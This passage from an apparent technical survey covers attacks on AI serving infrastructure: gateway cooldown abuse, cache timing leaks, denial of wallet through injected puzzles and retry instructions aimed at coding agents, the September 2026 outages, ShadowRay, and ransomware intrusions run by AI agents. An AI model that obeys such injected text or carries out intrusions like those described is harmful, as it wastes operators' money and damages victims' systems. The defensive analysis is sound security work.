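A tenant can also disrupt service for others without sending requests that need a lot of computation. A gateway that spreads traffic over several model servers may temporarily stop using a server that returns errors, a pause called a *cooldown*. This makes sense if the server is faulty, but a tenant who sends too many requests can also trigger a cooldown.

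*Cooldown Landmines* (2026) tests this on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but each server accepted only 6, and the main group of servers together accepted 12. One customer sent 14 requests, all within its quota. The gateway then sent a second customer's request to Europe, though it had previously sent that customer's requests to servers in the United States. The servers in this test were simulated, but a separate test with two real vLLM servers also produced both rerouting and refusals. Rerouting could be a serious problem for a customer whose data must stay in one country. The gateway wrongly treats one customer's excess requests as a fault in a shared server. An operator can keep quotas within what the servers can handle, or count such errors against the customer that caused them.

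Shared caches create a similar problem. Servers often keep the cache for a prompt's opening after a request finishes so that later requests can reuse it. A tenant that keeps sending new openings can push out other tenants' openings, which the server then has to process again. This can happen even if tenants can't use each other's stored openings, because they still compete for the same memory. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) proposes counting this memory pressure against the tenant that creates it, while still letting tenants borrow idle space.

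Keeping tenants' stored openings separate protects privacy, though. A stored opening makes the response start sooner, so a customer can use timing to check whether someone else has recently sent a particular text. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that a few ordinary accounts are enough to do this. Separate caches prevent it between accounts, but tenants can then no longer reuse the stored text they have in common. The method in *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates only openings whose reuse looks suspicious, and it achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower delays than giving each user a separate cache. A provider that separates every user has more prefill work to do and therefore less spare capacity during an attack.

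### Requests that stall or crash the server

Some requests do damage by triggering a bug in the server, even if they need little computing power. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such bugs with a *fuzzer*, a program that tries many varied inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers alter one input at a time, but this one varied the timing and combination of many requests, including cancelled ones, because servers often fail only when particular requests overlap.

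Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own copies of vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, both with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed 10, and two of those have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. An attacker would need only ordinary access to the server's API.

In one case on vLLM, a request that combined documented options made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stalled their requests completely. This happened because the operating system kept interrupting the loop that drives all requests on the server. The server stayed up and reported no error. Kubernetes restarts a container that crashes, but a stalled server might still pass a simple health check. A better check would send a short prompt and time the response.

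A bug in the model server SGLang caused a crash. SGLang can load small add-ons, called *LoRA adapters*, that adapt one shared model for different customers. When memory ran short, a mix of requests with and without adapters could leave the scheduler with the wrong list of loaded adapters. The server then built an invalid batch and shut down. It often handled other requests normally before it crashed, so it was hard to tell from the logs which requests were responsible.

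Rejecting malformed requests would not have prevented either failure, because each request was valid by itself. Operators have to install the developers' fixes, and can run several separate copies of the server so that one crash doesn't affect every customer. Installing fixes promptly also matters because seven of the findings involved corrupted or badly isolated data, and in one of them part of one user's request could end up in another user's answer.

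### Denial of wallet

An attacker can also try to make a service too expensive to run. Engineers call this *denial of wallet* or *economic denial of service*. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses the second term. The attack often exploits *automatic scaling*, in which the hosting software rents more servers as the load grows, so the operator's bill increases even though users may notice little.

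Suppose a company normally runs four GPU servers at $20 an hour each and lets its software add more until there are 40. An attacker who keeps all 40 busy for a 48-hour weekend adds 36 × $20 × 48 = $34,560 to the bill. Service may also be slow while the new servers start.

The attacker may pay little of the cost. Someone billed by the token pays for the attack, but Liu and colleagues note that many chatbots charge a flat monthly fee or nothing, so the provider bears nearly all the extra cost. If a shop builds a free assistant on another company's model, the shop pays for every token its visitors use. Attackers who use stolen API keys also leave someone else to pay.

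The attacker doesn't need to use the service. In *OverThink*, Kumar and colleagues placed irrelevant puzzles in web pages that a model read while answering someone else's question. The model worked on the puzzles in its hidden reasoning, which grew by up to 12, 13 and 46 times on three sets of questions. It usually still gave the right answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. The attacker needs to be able to edit something the model will read, and to try the method on that model or a similar one.

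The same method worked on *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run software. When Kumar and colleagues placed puzzles in files that the agents read, reasoning rose up to 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode with the Kimi K2.6 model. The agents' programs still passed all their tests. The extra cost of each task was small. Even OpenCode averaged fewer than 10,000 reasoning tokens, which would cost less than $2.70 at the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens. The attack would only become expensive if many agents read the same page or file.

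Agents that make many calls to a model are more exposed, because they usually resend the whole task history with each call. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) measures this by dividing the total input tokens of all calls by those of the first. If an agent makes ten calls of 10,000 tokens each, the result is 10. If a web page adds 20,000 useless tokens after the first call, the other nine calls contain 30,000 tokens each and the result rises to 28. Many providers charge less for cached input, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count.

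In *CARI* (2026), coding agents read hostile text containing instructions to expect repeated failures and keep trying. Normal tasks averaged about 6,000 tokens. Successful attacks with a target of 100 attempts averaged 12 million, about 2,000 times as many. That average excludes runs in which the model refused the instructions, and the agent software had no step limit. A limit of 20 steps would have ended most of the waste early, but it would also have stopped some long, useful tasks.

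### Defences and what they cost honest users

Limits on requests per minute do little to stop these attacks, since the one on the four graphics cards in *ThinkTrap* stayed within the common limit of ten. A token quota more closely reflects the computation used, provided it counts the answer and any hidden reasoning. But the provider doesn't know how long an answer will be when the request arrives. It can reserve the maximum length from the customer's quota, which may block other requests unnecessarily, or count tokens as the model generates them, which may cut off an answer halfway.

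Token counts are also a poor measure of memory use. An answer takes up more memory as it grows and holds that memory until it finishes. If the model writes at a steady pace, one answer of 131,072 tokens uses about 65 times as much memory, summed over time, as the same number of tokens split into answers of 2,000. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting how much of the KV cache each customer can hold. If the limit were a tenth of the 500 GB in the earlier example, a customer could run only one conversation of maximum length at a time, which might frustrate a law firm with several long contracts to analyse. The limit also has to cover all of a person's or company's accounts together, because an attacker can open several.

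Caps on the length of answers are easier to introduce, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In Li and colleagues' test on graphics cards, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, one of 256 still allowed a clear slowdown, and only one of 128 kept the service stable. That is about a hundred words, and few people would pay for a chatbot with such short answers. However, Wang and colleagues' memory attack did not increase the wait for the first token on a version of Llama 3.1 that was limited to 8,192 tokens of prompt and answer together and tended to stop early. Even that limit would be too low for the average Sudoku puzzle in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

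*Fair scheduling* divides the server's time among requests so that none can monopolise it. Li and colleagues tested a version that gave each request a turn of 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service available when a single user attacked it, but it often interrupted long legitimate tasks, and several simultaneous attackers could still fill the queue. A server can also let small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit in the available memory, which removes most of the queueing that the memory attack depends on. The large request may wait indefinitely if small ones keep coming, so the server needs to limit how often others can overtake it.

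Some schedulers predict the length of each answer and run the short ones first. *Clairvoyant* proposes this for servers that handle one request at a time, so that short requests don't wait behind long ones. This gives customers a reason to make their answers look shorter to the scheduler. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) added text to requests, which made the scheduler underestimate the answer's length by up to 83.4%. In tests on their own server, the altered requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average, while other users waited longer. The attacker needed full access to the model and the predictor, and some of the answers got worse. Sorting the predictions into a few broad groups reduced the advantage, because a slightly lower estimate often fell in the same group.

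Filters that look for suspicious prompts seem much less promising. Liu and colleagues' questions got past a combined check of prompts and answers 98.4% of the time. Li and colleagues tried a detector for repetitive answers, but it slowed the server even before the attack had much effect and only delayed the collapse. A provider can also look for customers who almost always trigger the longest possible answers. This is a reasonable way to choose accounts for closer inspection, but automatic blocking would also block some mathematicians and programmers who ask difficult questions.

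Spending limits are the most direct protection against denial of wallet. An operator can cap the number of servers that automatic scaling may add, and give each user and each agent task a budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) keeps an agent's budget in the program that runs the agent, where text from a web page or tool can't change it. With a single limit for the whole company, an attacker who uses it up can shut the service down for everyone until the operator raises it. Separate budgets keep most of the service running, but users who reach theirs through legitimate use still have to wait or pay more.

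## The outages of 3 September 2026 and shared computing capacity

A model service can also fail without hostile traffic, for example when a data centre loses power. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, and none of their developers blamed an attack. Grok's developer traced its outage to a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Anthropic also rents computing capacity. OpenAI has no known connection to the site.

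### What happened that morning

According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Claude's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok failed seven minutes later. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, followed more than an hour after that. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

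| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:07 | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | "Routing error" |

IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status updates, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 6:41, but two of its models were still failing at 8:25. The trouble also spread to Anthropic's customers. Pingoru (2026), an outage tracker, lists a disruption of more than two hours at Cursor, a coding tool that uses Claude.

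ChatGPT's recovery time is less clear. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) says that OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17 but later recorded more errors. OpenAI closed the incident at 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for between 34 and 93 minutes. After the repair, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

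Google's Gemini may have had problems too. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) mentions a sharp rise in complaints and failed API requests between about 7:45 and 8:15, but Google's public service record shows no incident.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok and formerly called xAI, apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". The apology didn't name the partners or explain the outage. The following week, 杨 reported in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* (Chinese for "SpaceX overhauls how it builds AI data centres") that construction work had accidentally affected a power line. According to 杨, who draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*,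 SpaceX said the failure also affected companies that rent capacity from it, including Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Some Claude users received an "overloaded" error, as would be expected if many machines had suddenly become unavailable. The Memphis outage therefore probably caused at least part of Claude's outage, though Anthropic did not publicly name a supplier. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved requests to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from which it also rents capacity, but it could also have fixed a fault of its own.

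There is much less reason to connect ChatGPT's outage with Memphis. SpaceX is not among the six infrastructure suppliers OpenAI listed in July. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a theory from users of the social network X that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. A surge in traffic can expose an unnoticed routing fault, but a routing error can just as easily occur when traffic is low, and OpenAI has published no traffic figures that would settle the question.

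The theory fits Gemini somewhat better. Complaints about Gemini rose within minutes of ChatGPT's failure, more than an hour after Memphis went down, so users switching from ChatGPT seem a more likely explanation than lost capacity.

A surge of this kind can bring down a healthy service. Suppose two rival services can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. One fails, and half its users switch to the other, which now receives 105 requests a second and has to refuse some. Many programs automatically resend a refused request, perhaps several times, and these *retries* add to the load, causing more requests to fail and be resent. The second service may stay overloaded even after the first has recovered.

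### Failure domains and correlated failure

A *failure domain* is everything that a single fault can take down. One failed chip might stop a single model server, while a damaged power line can stop a whole data centre. A faulty software update can stop every machine that receives it, wherever those machines are. Failures are *correlated* if they happen at the same time more often than chance would predict, usually because the affected services share a failure domain.

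This makes a large difference to anyone who pays for a backup. A service with 99% uptime is down 1% of the time. If two such services fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so at least one of them works 99.99% of the time. If the failures are correlated, the formula is

share of time both are down = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of time each service is down and r is the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together).

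| Assumption | At least one works | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 99.89% | 9.5 |
| A shared supplier causes half of each service's downtime | 99.50% | 44 |
| The services always fail together | 99% | 88 |

Even a weak correlation between two services' outages makes the time both are down about eleven times as long as it would be if the outages were independent. A customer usually can't calculate the correlation in advance, because shared outages are too rare and suppliers don't publish enough about what they depend on.

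The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often an overlap like that of 3 September would happen by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures for 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If these failures were independent, both services would be down together for an average of 2.8 minutes in 90 days. An overlap of 34 to 93 minutes would then happen once every three to eight years. An event that rare could still be a coincidence. The true interval may be shorter, since outages probably cluster in working hours, when engineers make changes and demand is high.

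### When a shared supplier fails

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a *race condition*, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Tauschek explains that the bug left an empty entry in the system that tells programs where to find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in one US region. Other parts of AWS relied on the database, so AWS also had trouble starting new virtual machines, distributing traffic and checking identities. After DynamoDB returned, backlogs and unstable health checks delayed recovery, and the whole incident lasted more than 14 hours. It disrupted many services, including ChatGPT.

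A second supplier doesn't help if it depends on the first. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its APIs returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services for two hours and 28 minutes because one of its storage products relied on an outside supplier that failed during the Google incident. A company that used Google to run its models and Cloudflare's Turnstile to keep out bots could have lost both.

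According to OpenAI, routine maintenance by a supplier caused a regional outage on 23 July 2026, and automatic flood protection made it worse. The supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to more network devices than planned and removed routes that OpenAI's services needed to reach each other. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere 65 minutes after the errors started.

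A single fault can also take down several products from the same company. On 25 July 2026, one incompatible settings change disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Codex together, OpenAI reports. A business that keeps an API account in case ChatGPT fails would have had no working backup that morning.

### Counting outages from user complaints

The most widely reported figures on AI outages come from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) names the analyst as Luke Kehoe. The study covers 3.72 million US reports on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, AWS and Azure over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026.

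Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in that year's last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Ookla counted each service separately, so a day on which three fail can add three to the total.

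Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 high-signal days in early 2026, but the method probably exaggerates its share. Claude received almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, about 195 days into the period, and those months lower its median to roughly the level of a quiet day after that date. As Claude gained users, an outage of the same severity would also have produced more reports and passed the threshold more easily. Excluding Claude, the increase is much smaller, from at most six high-signal days in early 2025 to 12 in early 2026 across the other three apps.

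ChatGPT had only two high-signal days in that quarter, though it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025. Its high normal level of complaints makes the tenfold threshold harder to reach. Its median was lower in April 2026 than a year before, which suggests that it had become more reliable, unless its users had become less likely to report problems.

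User reports can reveal trouble early, sometimes before a company admits to it. But people also report faults in their own internet connection, blame the wrong company or visit Downdetector because they have read about an outage. User reports also don't count programs that can't reach an API, and the totals depend on which site people visit. On 3 September, Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 user reports an hour for ChatGPT, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) gives a peak of 185 for Claude. These figures don't show that 17 times as many people lost access to Claude. The companies' own uptime figures avoid some of these problems, but each company decides what counts as downtime.

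### What an attacker would gain

An attacker can disrupt several AI companies by attacking one supplier they share. The supplier may also be easier to attack than its customers. An AI company can filter floods of traffic and check every request, but these measures don't protect a power line outside a data centre that it rents. An extortionist who could stop several services at once would also have more leverage.

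Access to a supplier's control plane would be especially valuable to an attacker. The Google Cloud update spread worldwide in seconds and did its damage by accident, and an intruder with the right to distribute settings might be able to cause the same damage on purpose. Suppliers can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve such changes and by releasing them in one region before the others. These safeguards delay every change, including urgent security fixes.

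An outage can also help an attacker who wants to steal data. Engineers busy with the outage are more likely to overlook unusual traffic, and customers may switch in a hurry to a backup system with weaker access controls. The backup system therefore needs the same protection as the normal one.

Attackers would first have to find the shared supplier. Public lists of suppliers help, and so do accidental outages, since anyone can see which services fail together. The damage would be harder to predict, partly because outsiders don't know how quickly a supplier's customers can switch to another one.

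### Redundancy and its price

*Redundancy* means having more equipment or suppliers than normal operation requires, and *failover* means switching to the spares when something breaks. The Memphis data centres apparently had little of either. 杨 reports that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with a fraction of the redundancy usual at large cloud companies, so one piece of failed equipment could stop an entire cluster. Builders finished the first, which had 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. A new management team, in place since late June, is adding backup power and cooling, and is testing sites more thoroughly before they open. This will probably slow SpaceX's expansion.

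Spreading a service over several regions protects it against local failures, such as a cut power line, only if the remaining regions have enough spare capacity to take over the work. If n equal regions share the load and one fails, each of the others has to carry n/(n − 1) times its usual load. The service therefore needs twice its normal capacity with two regions, but only 25% extra with five. OpenAI describes an outage in which cloud maintenance disabled one copy of a database used for checking identities. The remaining copies in the region could not handle the full workload, and many ChatGPT users could not load or continue their conversations.

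Keeping ten GPU servers idle as a backup costs about $1.75 million a year at the $20 an hour assumed in the earlier example. If the 13 hours of downtime that Notebookcheck reports for Claude over 90 days are typical, a customer would need the backup for about 53 hours a year, at roughly $33,000 per hour of use. The customer can recover some of the money by using the servers for work that can wait, such as testing, and stopping that work when the backup is needed. Renting extra machines only when a service fails is much cheaper, but other customers may want them at the same time. *Reserved capacity*, which a supplier guarantees in return for a regular payment, avoids that competition unless the supplier itself is down.

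Using several suppliers protects against a wider range of failures than using several regions of one supplier. But the AI company then has to make its models run on different chips, keep each copy up to date and commit a great deal of money. If Anthropic kept a tenth of its SpaceX capacity free for emergencies, that tenth would cost $125 million a month.

Customers who want a second model provider have a smaller version of the same problem. Tauschek advises them to test the backup on their real prompts and tools, because models are not interchangeable, and to check that it meets their rules on where data may go. They also have to keep a contract active for a service they rarely use, along with another set of credentials that thieves could steal.

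A smaller fallback model is cheaper. A shop could run one on its own server to answer questions about opening hours while the main model is down, and queue complicated complaints for later. The answers will be worse, and for some work, such as reviewing contracts, no answer may be better than an unreliable one.

Companies also need to practise failover so that it works during an outage. Engineers can switch off a region or a model provider and measure how long the service takes to recover. These tests take time and occasionally cause a real outage. OpenAI says that since the July failure it has been expanding such tests and working on software that recommends when to move traffic. Engineers also need the failover instructions and monitoring tools to stay available during an outage. When an AWS storage service failed in 2017, AWS couldn't update its own status page properly because the page's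 administration tool relied on that service.

A *circuit breaker* is software that helps prevent surges of retries. It stops sending requests to a failing service for a while, then tries a few before restoring normal traffic. This means some requests will wait or fail even after the service has recovered. AI agents need more care because one failed request can interrupt a long task. The agent's software can save its progress regularly and check which actions it has already completed. Otherwise, an agent that was issuing a refund when the model went down might start again and pay the customer twice.

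## Attacks on AI servers left open to the internet

Many AI servers carry out commands from anyone who can connect, so an intruder doesn't need a stolen password or a hidden bug. Since at least September 2023, criminals have used such servers to mine cryptocurrency, collect credentials and run models at the owners' expense. Nearly all the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and outsiders can check only some of it.

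### Why the software has no login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. A developer submits code, called a job, and Ray runs it on whichever machines in the cluster have free processors or GPUs. Ray's *Security* guide warns that anyone who can reach the dashboard, the web page for managing a cluster, can run any code on that cluster. Ray relies on the surrounding network for protection, which is reasonable in a laboratory where only a few colleagues can connect.

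Other AI tools come from similar settings. Ollama runs models on a person's own computer, Marimo is a *notebook* (a page where researchers write and run code), and Langflow and Flowise let people assemble AI applications from ready-made blocks. All four ship without a login, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Gateways such as LiteLLM use keys, but some operators never change the default key.

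A program can be set to accept connections either from its own machine only or from every network the machine is attached to. A developer may choose the second setting because a colleague can't connect, but it exposes the program to the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall. Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring programs as they run, found in 2024 that many ready-made files for installing Ray in the cloud used this setting. The official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes also encouraged it.

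The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, so many of the others were probably online only briefly. Roughly half of all the servers could run code or use other systems as well as answer questions.

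### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers had submitted their programs to Ray as jobs. The earliest sign was a *reverse shell* from 5 September 2023, a connection that a hijacked machine opens to the attacker and that lets the attacker run commands on that machine. Firewalls that block incoming traffic often allow these outgoing connections. MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors, but it relies on security researchers' reports and does not independently confirm them.

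The clusters held credentials for databases, cloud accounts, OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Some also held SSH keys, which log a user in to remote machines. One set of keys gave access to every machine in its cluster, which would have made lateral movement easy. Tokens for Hugging Face would have let the attackers replace models that other people download. Ray's job histories show that the attackers copied password hashes, which can be used to check guesses at the original passwords. Oligo showed that the attackers could read most of the other credentials, but not that they used them.

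The most visible use of the machines was cryptocurrency mining. Oligo estimated that the computing power the attackers might have taken was worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is based on rental prices, and mining usually earns much less than the machines cost to rent. The most expensive machine in Oligo's comparison cost $858,480 a year on AWS, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year.

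*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers who used the name IronErn440. It may have begun in September 2024, but Oligo noticed it in November 2025. By then the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000. That count comes from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, so others can repeat it. But it includes decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz did not say how many of the servers they had confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised.

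Within a cluster, the attackers used Ray's scheduler, which normally distributes the owner's work, to run their program on every node. To reach other clusters, hijacked machines sent a small test job to Ray dashboards around the world. Any server that ran the job contacted an address the attackers were monitoring. They then sent it the full program, and it began searching for other servers too.

The attackers looked especially for Nvidia A100 chips, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour. Ray wasn't tracking the mining program, so on one machine its dashboard showed no GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied. An operator could have spotted this by comparing the dashboard with the GPU's own readings. The attackers also used only about 60% of a cluster's processors, gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes and shut down rival groups' miners.

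One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another victim's server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers also ran a denial-of-service tool against a port that mining pools often use, perhaps to hurt competitors. GitHub, where the attackers stored their programs, blocked their account on 17 November, but they opened another within two hours.

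### A flaw or a deployment error

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four. The fifth was the missing login, which Anyscale (2023) said in *Update on Ray CVEs* was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". It argued that Ray exists to run code for its users, and that anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the boundary the operator is supposed to guard. Anyscale also feared that a login would provide a "facade of security" and make operators careless about their networks. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

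Oligo objected mainly to the practical effect of this position. The CVE catalogue listed the missing login with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 but marked it "disputed". Many security scanners skip disputed entries, so companies that relied on them got no warning. Companies that did hear about the missing login had no corrected version to install. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still has the "disputed" label.

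In November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, the Anyscale blog post *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced a built-in login for open-source Ray, calling it a "missing layer". Users log in with a token, a secret string that every machine in the cluster shares. In the first version, the login was off by default. VulnCheck, a security company, registered that default as a new flaw with a severity of 9.3. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later, after a dispute review found that it conflicted with the older entry and was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model. By that reasoning, a company can keep this kind of flaw from counting as a vulnerability by stating that customers must protect the network themselves.

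A later flaw weakened the argument for relying on the network for protection. It left Ray open to a *rebinding attack*, in which a malicious web page tricks a visitor's browser into sending requests to a server that only the visitor's machine can reach. An attacker could therefore send commands through a developer's browser to a Ray cluster behind a firewall. Anyscale recommended the token login against this attack because the web page can't read or guess the token.

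Anyscale has since changed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a developer's own machine, though one common way of starting them still gives only a warning if no token exists. Version 2.61 does the same for all clusters. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

Anyscale correctly argued that a login can't replace a protected network, but its default settings were unsafe for two years, and defaults matter most to people who haven't read the security guide. Operators still need a firewall in front of the Ray dashboard and should use Anyscale's free tool to check that no port is open to the internet. Tenants who don't trust each other need separate clusters, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs from each other.

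### What decoy servers recorded

A *honeypot* is a decoy server that records what attackers do to it. In 2026, the cloud-security company Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days with LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow, Flowise, the agent framework LangChain, the database ChromaDB and other AI tools. Wiz reported sustained attacks but did not say how many there were or how soon the first one came.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's decoys received nearly 10,000 attack attempts and that attackers were exploiting a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, but one automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so the total doesn't show how many attackers there were. Both companies sell security products, but they ran separate decoys, which makes the general finding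 that attackers target exposed AI servers more credible.

The attacks on LiteLLM that Wiz describes used two flaws in its support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard that lets AI agents use outside tools. In one, the gateway treated a visitor with an invalid token as a user with no restrictions, so a single character worked as a token. In the other, a function for testing a tool's settings ran any command those settings contained. Attackers used it to run a script that installed a mining program and then sent back a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. Exploiting the second flaw normally required a login, but attackers could bypass the login through a flaw in another component. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises upgrading to LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later, which fixes both MCP flaws.

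Wiz also saw attacks on agents that had permission to run commands. The attackers apparently told an agent to look up an internet address they controlled. If the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had obeyed, even though they couldn't see its output. Successful attacks ended with a mining program. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, so it reconstructed the wording of the instructions.

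After breaking in, the attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, since it was not in any file on the decoy. They also asked the gateway which model was answering, which Wiz thinks helped them decide whether to steal the keys, use the model themselves or move on. A gateway holds keys for several AI companies, so breaking into one can be worth more than breaking into a single model server.

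An open model server is valuable to attackers even if it holds no credentials. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, reports that an attacker's automated hacking tool used a model on a victim's open Ollama server. The model was a version of Llama without its safety training. The victim paid for the computing, and its server might have looked to outsiders like the source of the attacks.

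### Intrusions run by AI agents

Morin works for Sysdig, a cloud-security company that reported several intrusions in 2026 in which an AI agent chose and carried out the steps. Sysdig calls the operator of such an agent an *agentic threat actor*. The evidence for these cases comes from Sysdig's own recordings.

| Attack (2026) | Way in | What the agent reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Marimo notebook | An internal database |
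| 29 May | Marimo notebook | The host machine and a Kubernetes cluster's stored secrets |
| JADEPUFFER, first report | Langflow | A production database server |
| JADEPUFFER, second report | The same Langflow server | The host machine, to run ransomware |

The 10 May attack moved from the notebook to the database in less than an hour, and Sysdig says copying the database took less than two minutes. The agent also sent 12 requests to the victim's cloud account from 11 network addresses in 22 seconds. An alarm that counts suspicious requests from each address would probably have missed this.

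Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, describes the attack of 29 May. Marimo had a flaw that let anyone open its command terminal without logging in. Marimo's container also had access to the *Docker socket*, the channel through which programs tell Docker to start containers. The attacking agent used the socket to start a new container with full access to the host's files. It then took the notebook's service-account token and read the secrets (stored passwords and keys) in the surrounding Kubernetes namespace, a named section of a cluster. Updating Marimo to version 0.23.0 fixes the flaw. Operators can prevent the later steps by keeping the Docker socket out of application containers and denying the service account access to secrets it doesn't need.

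Sysdig calls the operator of the other two attacks JADEPUFFER. In the first, described by Clark (2026) in *JADEPUFFER*, the agent entered through a Langflow function that ran submitted code without asking for a login. The developers had fixed this flaw in version 1.3.0, and it had been on the US government's list of exploited flaws since May 2025. The agent searched the server for credentials, then logged in to a separate database server as administrator. Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and later deleted whole databases.

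The agent's program displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so Clark concludes that paying the ransom would not have helped. But the agent read its programs' output, so the operator's logs may still contain the key. According to a comment in the code, the agent had copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

Clark argues that an agent was in charge, partly because the code contained long explanatory comments. These are fairly weak evidence, since a person could have pasted in code written by a language model. The timing is stronger evidence. After one failed login, the attacker found the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds, and it made similar corrections throughout the attack. It also acted on text in a way that required understanding it.

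*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who objects that coverage of the attack left out the human operator. Walton thinks this person directed the agent and appeared unskilled, since a competent extortionist would have kept the key. This fits Sysdig's evidence, which shows what the agent did after it got in but not who chose the target.

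### Ransomware aimed at models

JADEPUFFER returned in July 2026 with ENCFORGE, which Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER evolves* as ransomware built to destroy AI models. It encrypts about 180 file types, including the common formats for model weights, training data and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. Clark's best evidence that the program targets AI is its help text, which gives add-ons for fine-tuned models as an example of additional files to encrypt.

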